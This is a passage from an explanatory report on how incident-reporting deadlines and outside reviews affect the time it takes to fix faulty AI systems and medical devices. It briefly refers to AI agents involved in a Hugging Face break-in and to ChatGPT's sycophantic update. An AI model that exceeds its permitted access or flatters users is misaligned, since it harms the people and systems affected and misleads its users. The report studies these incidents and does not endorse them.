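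These deadlines do not cover the part of the update lag before a failure is discovered. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, explains that California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers an incident. The EU periods likewise depend on when the company becomes aware of one. A company that takes three months to notice a failure can report it two weeks after that and still be on time.

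The laws also set no deadline for the repair. A California incident report contains the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the statute as published by Counsel Stack. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it is unclear what a report will lead to. The EU goes further. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to investigate and take corrective action "without delay", but it gives no number of days. During an investigation, providers must also inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. A provider that wants to retrain quickly should therefore keep a copy of the faulty version and notify the authorities first.

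Earlier reports can still shorten the lag indirectly. Officials can warn other developers with the same weakness or press a slow company to act, and a legal deadline gives staff a reason to escalate a warning. The public may learn little, however, because people can't obtain California's incident reports through public records requests, and the state will begin publishing summaries only in 2027 (CalMatters, 2025). Under the law, officials could learn of an incident within 15 days while voluntary public disclosure continues to take months, as it did for many of the agent incidents in Manifold Security's ledger.

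Such deadlines would probably have changed little in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI disclosed its role sooner than any ordinary deadline would have required. The long delays came before staff recognised how serious the agents' activity was, and a deadline only helps if someone recognises that an event falls under it. Even after the break-in, OpenAI might have had nothing to report under California's law, because most of the law's reporting categories require death, injury or a catastrophe.

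### When a review is worth the wait

An outside review of an update is worth its delay if it prevents more harm than the wait allows:

Chance the update is harmful × share of harmful updates the review catches × harm each would do before withdrawal > harm per day from the existing failure × coverage of the repair × days of review

Suppose a faulty device harms one patient a week, and a repair would prevent 90% of those cases. Delaying the repair for a 90-day review would allow about 12 avoidable injuries. If 1 update in 20 has a hidden fault that would injure 100 people before anyone withdrew it, and the review catches half of such faults, the review prevents 2.5 injuries on average, so releasing the repair at once is better. The review prevents more injuries than the delay allows only if a hidden fault would injure more than about 460 people.

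Updates sometimes make a system worse, as the releases that introduced Waymo's school bus fault and ChatGPT's flattery did. Neither company needed a regulator's approval to change its software, so Waymo could install its repair and OpenAI could restore the old model without waiting for it. An outside review would have caught these faults only if it had tested for them. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so the update might well have passed under a change control plan built around the company's existing tests.

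Medical device reviews miss faults too. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) describes a study of 950 AI devices, 60 of which were recalled a total of 182 times. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error. These figures can't show whether review is worthwhile, because they leave out faulty devices that the FDA rejected or manufacturers corrected before approval.

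A plan agreed in advance shortens the wait. If the manufacturer's own tests took 10 days, the delay in the example would lead to 1.3 injuries instead of 12, and testing would be worthwhile even for modest risks. This assumes that the manufacturer's tests catch about as many faults as the FDA would. The manufacturer has an interest in passing its own update, which is a good reason to set the pass mark before anyone knows the results.

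The FDA is considering a larger shift towards monitoring. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, whose behaviour can change through new instructions or guardrails as well as a new model. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency may accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Patients could get new devices and repairs sooner, but more patients would use a device before anyone had found its faults. The trade would work badly if regulators relied on the existing adverse event database, which misses gradual decline. Manufacturers would need to compare a device's answers with patients' eventual diagnoses, which can take months for a disease like pulmonary fibrosis. In the group used to test Fibresolve, the median wait from first assessment to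 final diagnosis was 213 days.
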